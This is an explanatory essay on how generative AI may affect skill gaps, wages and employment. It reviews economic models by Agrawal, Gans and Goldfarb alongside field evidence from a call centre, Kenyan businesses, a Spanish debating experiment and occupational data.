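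In *When GenAI increases inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2024) ran that competition with 142 students at two Spanish universities in March and April 2023. They debated economic policy one on one, with three minutes for an opening speech and two for a reply. Nobody could use AI in the first round. Then half the students, chosen at random, got 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could prepare the remaining debates with it, while the others could use only the ordinary internet. Three expert judges who knew nothing about the experiment scored each recording out of 50.

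On average, ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference. Students on merit scholarships scored 11.8 percent more points with it, while the rest scored 1.5 percent more, a difference that could easily be chance. The updated magazine article says stronger debaters were 12 percent more likely to win, but that figure is for points. Scholarship students did win more often with ChatGPT, though this effect was no longer significant after Roldán-Monés adjusted for differences between the students.

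About 21 students had scholarships, and only nine or so of them used ChatGPT, so the main result depends on very few people. A second comparison gives it some support, since students who scored in the top half in the first round gained and those in the bottom half didn't. The judges' detailed marks also fit the 2025 model fairly well. ChatGPT helped students without scholarships state their position clearly, while scholarship students improved in credibility, rhetoric, rebuttal and the quality of their arguments. Agrawal and colleagues interpret clarity as implementation and the rest as judgment. Roldán-Monés instead argues that nobody can paste an answer into a live debate, and that abler students are better at getting useful material out of ChatGPT and using it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and it tested a 2023 chatbot that most of the students had never used before.

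### Whether better tools protect people from full automation

*Bicycles for the Mind* also makes a more hopeful claim, which it calls a paradox. If better tools make a person's judgment more valuable, firms have more reason to keep that person, so full automation becomes less attractive as AI improves.

The claim depends on the paper's definition of automation, in which someone fixes the system's judgment before the work begins, and that judgment can at best equal the judgment of the person the system replaces. The worker with $s = 1$ and $\Gamma = 1$ is worth 0.8 without a tool and 1.0 with one of quality 0.2. An automated system would be worth 0.90 if it missed a fifth of the opportunities this worker would spot and a tenth of the payoffs, succeeded in 90 percent of its attempts, and cost 0.1 per attempt. The firm would replace the worker with this system if the worker had no tool, but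 would keep a worker who had the tool.

But only the tool has improved in that comparison. If the same progress in AI also halves the share of opportunities the system misses, from a fifth to a tenth, the system's value rises to 1.10 and the firm automates after all. The paradox holds only if progress improves the person's tool more than it improves the machine working alone, and the model assumes this by leaving the machine unchanged.

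The AI agents of late 2026 don't fit the definition well. A coding agent runs its program, reads the error message, changes its plan and tries again. It may also notice a fault that nobody asked it to look for, which is opportunity judgment by the paper's definition. Its developers trained it beforehand, but it chooses what to do next based on what it has just found. Goldfarb conceded in 2026 that a machine with enough data can in principle learn to predict judgment, which is hard to reconcile with the 2025 claim.

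*The Last Human Gate* (2026), a paper on automating governance reviews, points out that an agent's high success rate on routine cases doesn't show how much work the exceptions leave for people. If 90 reviews out of 100 take an hour each and the other ten take nine hours each, a system that handles all 90 routine ones removes only half the hours. People may therefore keep a good deal of work for some time, even if the machine's judgment improves, because the hard cases take so long.

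The historical examples Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb give support a similar but weaker conclusion. The economists note that AT&T took nearly a century to fully automate telephone switching, which shows that the last human tasks can survive for a long time and still be automated eventually.

### When the remaining tasks matter more

*O-Ring Automation*, a January 2026 paper by Gans and Goldfarb, gives a different reason why automation might raise pay. Their model builds on economist Michael Kremer's, which he named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. One bad part can ruin the whole product, so the model multiplies the quality levels of a job's tasks instead of adding them. Workers have a fixed number of hours, so when a machine takes over one task, they can spend more time on the others.

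Suppose a lawyer has six hours for document review, research and strategy, and the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it. Output is the product of the three qualities, so two hours on each task gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$. If a machine does the document review at quality 2, the lawyer can spend three hours on each of the other tasks, and output rises to $3 \times 3 \times 2 = 18$. Even a machine of quality 1, half as good as the lawyer was, raises output to 9.

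Firms may also adopt machines in batches. Suppose machines of quality 3 each cost 20 units of output. One machine raises output to 27 but leaves only 7 after its cost, which is less than the original 8. Two machines raise output to 54 and leave 14. A firm that considered one task at a time would never buy the first machine. Gans and Goldfarb therefore think that the usual measures of a job's exposure to AI, which add up its tasks one by one, overstate how many workers AI will displace.

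Whether the lawyer shares in the gain is another matter. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, that once AI does 90 percent of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent". Gans replies that this depends on demand, among other things. If clients want no more legal work than before, a firm whose lawyers each produce 18 instead of 8 needs fewer than half as many of them. He adds that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat. The example shows why. Suppose machines already do two of the tasks, and another of the same quality could do the third. Leaving aside what the machines cost, the lawyer's contribution is the output that the firm would lose without them:

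| Quality of each machine | Output with the lawyer | Output with machines only | Lawyer's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 96 | 64 | 32 |
| 5 | 150 | 125 | 25 |
| 6 | 216 | 216 | 0 |

As the machines improve, the lawyer's work becomes more valuable, but it quickly loses all its value once they can match a person who spends a full day on one task, so a rising wage is poor evidence that a job is safe.

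The economist Alex Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm gains more from automating the last human task in a job than from automating one of twenty, because only then can it save the whole wage. Jobs with few tasks may therefore be more exposed. Management consultants, who research, analyse, present and reassure clients, may be safer than long-haul truck drivers, who mainly drive, even though current AI can already help with more of the consultants' work.

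### If expert AI becomes abundant

In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) model an unlimited supply of AI that works on its own rather than as a tool. Amodei has called this "a country of geniuses in a data center". *Routine workers*, such as paralegals who apply precedents and programmers who use known algorithms, answer questions from existing knowledge. *Geniuses*, human or artificial, answer questions by creating new knowledge. A manager sends each question to whoever can add the most value.

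Answers from routine workers and AI geniuses are both worth less the further a question lies from what people already know. At distance $d$, a routine worker's answer is worth $1 - d/q$, where $q$ is the distance at which guessing from existing knowledge becomes useless. An AI genius's answer is worth $1 - \eta_{AI}d^2$, where a lower $\eta_{AI}$ means a more efficient AI. If $q = 0.4$ and $\eta_{AI} = 4$, the routine worker's answer to a question at distance 0.2 is worth 0.5, and the AI's answer is worth 0.84.

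In the short run, routine workers keep their questions only because, by assumption, managers haven't yet changed who gets which questions. AI geniuses take over the easier part of the human geniuses' work and also answer questions that nobody used to answer, while the human geniuses move to the questions furthest from existing knowledge. In the long run, managers send every question to the best source, and routine workers lose all their work if $\eta_{AI} \le 1/q^2$.

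That condition is easier to meet than the abstract suggests. Agrawal and colleagues say there that complete displacement may follow if AI comes close to the efficiency of human geniuses. But they assume $q$ is below one half, so $1/q^2$ is always above 4. An AI with an $\eta_{AI}$ of 4 or less can therefore give a useful answer to every question in the model, and it displaces every routine worker, however far it remains behind the best people. With a less efficient AI, routine workers would keep only the hardest questions they used to answer, because the AI is better at those closest to existing knowledge.

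The model in *Genius on Demand* leaves out wages and the cost of running the AI, so a routine worker can't keep a job by being cheaper. Agrawal and colleagues say that treating AI as an independent worker may miss its most promising uses, and suggest studying how people and AI could work together. For now, their two 2025 papers describe opposite prospects for a paralegal: AI is either a tool that saves the most effort for people with weak skills, or an independent worker to which the manager sends all the paralegal's work.

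## What the evidence shows about skills, wages and jobs

Economists have measured how AI changes the output of people who do the same job, and how earlier automation changed pay and entry in whole occupations. They still rely mostly on models to study inequality across the economy. An improvement at one of these levels doesn't guarantee one at the next. For example, a novice can match a veteran's output and still earn no more than before, and an occupation can become easier to enter while its pay falls.

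### Novices catch up in a call centre

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers most comes from *Generative AI at Work*, in which Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a large American software company. The agents, most of them in the Philippines, answered small businesses' technical questions by chat. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

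Two trainers introduced the assistant to 1,636 agents, a few at a time, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Before they got it, these agents resolved 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. To allow for this difference, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's results with the change among agents who didn't have the assistant at the time. The assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 15 percent on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents gained 30 percent, and agents with two months on the job who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months who worked without it. The best agents got slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

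The software's developers had trained it on past chats, giving extra weight to those of top performers, and weaker agents who used it began to write more like stronger ones. The weaker agents also seem to have learned from it, since they still worked faster than before when an outage cut off the suggestions. The software thus spread a scarce skill to people who lacked it, much as in the Turing Transformation. It also moved the best agents' knowledge into software that they don't own, which Brynjolfsson had warned about.

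### Kenyan businesses and the choice of advice

Weaker performers don't always gain. In a field experiment in Kenya, Otis, Clarke and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners a GPT-4-based assistant that offered business advice. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average revenues and profits. But the assistant made owners who had been doing badly do nearly 10 percent worse, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 percent.

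Both groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but they differed in which advice they acted on. In the terms of Agrawal and colleagues' 2025 model, that looks like a difference in payoff judgment. The Kenyan trial is better evidence for that model than the small Spanish debating competition. The number of entrepreneurs in the trial is given as 640 in an early version of the Kenyan paper and as over 300 in a later summary by the HBS AI Institute.

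The difference between the two workplaces probably has a lot to do with the kind of work. The call-centre software had learned which replies tended to solve a problem by drawing on a large stock of chats, and it made no suggestion where it had too little data. An agent could do well by accepting most of its suggestions. A shopkeeper who gets five plausible ideas for raising sales has no similar record of what worked, and a bad choice costs money.

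In most experiments so far, as in the call centre, AI helped weaker workers most. Bigoni, Ichino and colleagues (2025), in *Equalizer or amplifier?*, review studies that found this pattern in programming and professional writing, and a chess study in which AI helped the better players more. They call the evidence "fragmentary and inconclusive". They expect time pressure to favour more able people, because asking a good question and checking the answer both take time. Call-centre agents also work under time pressure, but they didn't have to ask the software anything.

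### Why pay may not follow output

The call-centre study has no data on individual pay. Managers said that agents earned an hourly wage plus bonuses for hitting targets, and that the bonuses made up 20 to 40 percent of a typical agent's pay.

Under such a scheme, a worker's output can rise without a lasting rise in pay, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a veteran resolves 2.5 problems an hour and a novice 1.5. Each earns 9 dollars an hour, plus another 3 for averaging at least 1.9 problems, so the veteran earns 12 dollars and the novice 9. With AI, the novice reaches 1.95 and also earns 12 dollars, which closes the pay gap. If the company then raises the target to 2.2, the novice's pay falls back to 9 dollars. The novice now produces 78 percent as much as the veteran, up from 60 percent, but the pay gap is as wide as before, and the company keeps the gain from the novice's extra output.

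The company might also hire more novices, because they are now more useful, or use better software to answer customers without human agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention both possibilities, but their data can't show which happened. Answering customers without human agents is more realistic now than when they collected the data, since GPT-3 was far weaker than the systems of late 2026.

### When machines take over an occupation's hardest tasks

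Computers provide decades of evidence on how automation affects pay and entry into occupations. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, study 303 American occupations from 1980 to 2018, as computers spread through offices and factories. They argue that the effect of automation depends on whether the machine takes over the harder or the easier part of a job.

They illustrate this with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both lost a lot of routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, while inventory clerks lost tasks such as computing prices and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. The pay figures below are adjusted for inflation.

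| Occupation | Workers in 1980 | Workers in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 13.07 dollars | 18.17 dollars |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | 14.30 dollars | 12.43 dollars |

Two occupations could easily be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson needed a measure of expertise that worked for all 303. They measure it by how rare the words in official job descriptions are. A word counts as expert if it is rare and appears mainly in one field. "Luminance", for example, is almost a thousand times rarer than "color". To score an occupation, they average over the words in each task and then over all its tasks. They also adjust for words such as "mop", which are rare in print but familiar to ten-year-olds.

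Next, they compare the government's job descriptions from 1977 with those from 2018. Because the two sets describe the same work in different words, a language model matches the tasks by meaning. A 1977 task with no close match in 2018 counts as removed. Dispatchers, for instance, lost the task of setting up and rerouting telegraph circuits, which lowered their score. Proofreaders no longer place the proof and the copy side by side on a reading board, and losing that simple task raised their score.

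The measure oddly ranks dental assistants above computer scientists, and it works badly for executives, whose tasks have vague descriptions such as "prepare plans". Even so, it accounts for about a third of the differences in average pay between occupations in 1980 and about half in 2018.

A rise of one standard deviation in an occupation's expertise goes with an 18 percent rise in pay. One standard deviation is a big change, since proofreaders and electricians are only 1.3 standard deviations apart and most occupations moved by less than 0.3 standard deviations in a decade. A rise of 0.1 standard deviations in a decade goes with a fall in employment of about 5 to 7 percent relative to other occupations.

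The Turing Transformation concerns the opposite case, in which a machine removes expert tasks. If the lost tasks lower an occupation's expertise by 0.1 standard deviations over a decade, Autor and Thompson's estimates imply that pay falls by about 1.5 percent and employment rises by about 7 percent, again relative to other occupations. But those figures hold the number of tasks constant. Each 1 percent of tasks lost is associated with a fall in employment of about 1.4 percent, so losing 5 percent of the occupation's tasks would cancel the extra jobs.

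Jobs can gain or lose tasks for many reasons, so Autor and Thompson also try to isolate the effect of computers. They calculate how each occupation's expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks, which are the ones computers do best. Pay changed as this calculation predicts, but employment did so only after they excluded four occupations in which it had collapsed: telephone operators, office machine operators, textile machine operators, and lathe and milling machine operators. They explain that their theory assumes some simple human work always remains, which wasn't true of these four. It is reasonable to exclude them when testing the theory, but nobody knows in advance which jobs will collapse in the same way, and the 2023 model also assumes that some human work remains.

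### Taxi drivers and the newcomers' pay

Thompson applies the same reasoning to taxi drivers in MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor*. Satellite navigation meant drivers no longer needed a detailed knowledge of local streets. Thompson describes the result as "lower wages, but many more drivers", but doesn't give a figure for either change. The effect of navigation is also hard to isolate, because ride-hailing companies such as Uber arrived in the same period and let people drive for money without a traditional taxi licence. A fall in drivers' earnings after Uber's arrival would also reflect the app and the looser rules.

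Drivers' average wage is the wrong measure for judging the Turing Transformation because it doesn't show whether newcomers earn more than they would in other jobs. Suppose experienced drivers earned 20 dollars an hour and navigation lowers the rate to 16. A newcomer who used to earn 13 in a warehouse gains 3 dollars an hour, even though average pay for drivers has fallen by a fifth. A newcomer who could have earned 17 elsewhere but took up driving for the flexible hours earns a dollar less. Employment figures count both as additional drivers, so they don't distinguish the two cases either.

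Inventory clerks earned an average of 12.43 dollars in 2018, less than in 1980. Cashiers averaged only about 10 dollars across the two years, so a cashier who became an inventory clerk probably gained, while a carpenter who did so would have lost. In Autor and Thompson's theory, automating expert tasks raises the pay of people who enter an occupation and lowers the pay of those already in it. Their data aren't precise enough to show whether average pay fell because established workers earned less or because people joined who would have earned less anyway.

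The historical evidence supports the claim that automating a scarce skill lets more people into a profession, at least where enough human work remains. It doesn't settle whether those people earn more than they would have elsewhere, which is how the Turing Transformation would benefit them. In an interview with Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb summarised the study as showing that more people enter the profession and wages "very likely" go down. He considers this the short-run result and expects professions to reorganise in the long run.

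### An estimate for the whole economy

Inequality across the economy also depends on pay differences between occupations, so it can change differently from inequality within a workplace. Computers may have affected it in opposite ways. Bigoni and colleagues describe British research on people born between 1940 and 1984, which suggests that computers widened the gap between university graduates and others but narrowed the gap within each group between people who scored high and low on tests of cognitive ability. The research can't fully separate the effects of computers from those of other changes over those decades.

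Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, try to estimate AI's overall effect with a model of the American labour market. Workers in the model differ in manual, maths, social, technical and verbal skills, choose an occupation each year, and learn by doing tasks that are slightly too hard for them. Pay adjusts as workers change occupations. AI can automate a task, augment everyone who does it, or simplify it so that it takes less skill to do.

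Simplification helps people who fall short of what a task requires. In the model, someone whose skill is one point too low on a seven-point scale is 4.3 percent less productive at the task than someone who meets the requirement. The loss grows with the square of the shortfall, so at two points it is about 16 percent. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, a worker who was two points short recovers most of that loss, while a colleague who already met the requirement gains nothing.

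In the version with moderate AI progress, average wages rise by 28 percent. The 90–10 ratio, which divides the wage of someone near the top of the pay scale by that of someone near the bottom, falls by 24 percent (for example, from 5 to 3.8). The ratio falls by 13 percent with slow progress and by 33 percent with rapid progress. Without simplification, inequality rises slightly.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb hoped AI would narrow pay gaps. In their 2023 model, this happens when a machine takes over a scarce skill completely, which opens the job to others. Althoff and Reichardt also find that pay gaps narrow, but automating the demanding tasks in a job contributes little. Nearly all the narrowing comes from people doing those tasks themselves with AI's help, as the call-centre agents did. The occupations that gain the most workers are also often the ones whose relative pay falls most, as in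 Autor and Thompson's data.

These results come from a model and depend on what went into it. Althoff and Reichardt estimated the workers' side from decades of American survey data, but they measured what AI can do by asking language models to rate each task. They assume that firms compete for workers and pay them what they add to output, so the model leaves out the bargaining power that worries Brynjolfsson. It also leaves out opportunity judgment, so its finding that inequality falls more under rapid progress does not test the forecast by Agrawal and colleagues that opportunity judgment will widen the gap again as AI improves.

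The main results also assume that everyone uses AI, but less skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add a cost of adopting AI that is highest for these workers, the 90–10 ratio falls by 15 percent instead of 24 percent, and the gain in average wages drops from 28 percent to 0.3 percent.

### Hiring and pay since ChatGPT

American payroll data look less encouraging for people at the start of their careers. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers in those occupations grew by 6 to 9 percent. In less exposed jobs, young workers did about as well as older ones. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

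This is compatible with the call-centre study, in which novices gained most, because that study measured what novices could do once they had the job. A company whose novices resolve 30 percent more problems may need fewer of them. Another possible explanation draws on Autor and Thompson's argument. Companies often give beginners the simpler parts of a job, such as routine coding. If AI takes over those parts, the remaining work needs more expertise, and the occupation becomes harder to enter.

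Entry-level employment fell in occupations where requests to Anthropic's model Claude suggest that people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, but not where they mostly use it for help. This is awkward for Agrawal and colleagues' argument that the distinction between automation and augmentation is a poor guide to who gains, but it doesn't refute it, because they never claimed that automation helps the people whose work it replaces. Their argument depends on someone else gaining, and a count of young workers in exposed occupations can't show whether anyone did.

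Danish data allow a closer look at pay because they link surveys about AI use to official records. The latest survey round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI. Employers had introduced chatbots and workers had taken on new AI-related tasks, but these changes had not yet shown up in earnings or recorded hours.

In a 2026 interview with Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb said that automating what people at the top do "could superpower everybody else". He stressed the word "could" because so far it "hasn't really happened".
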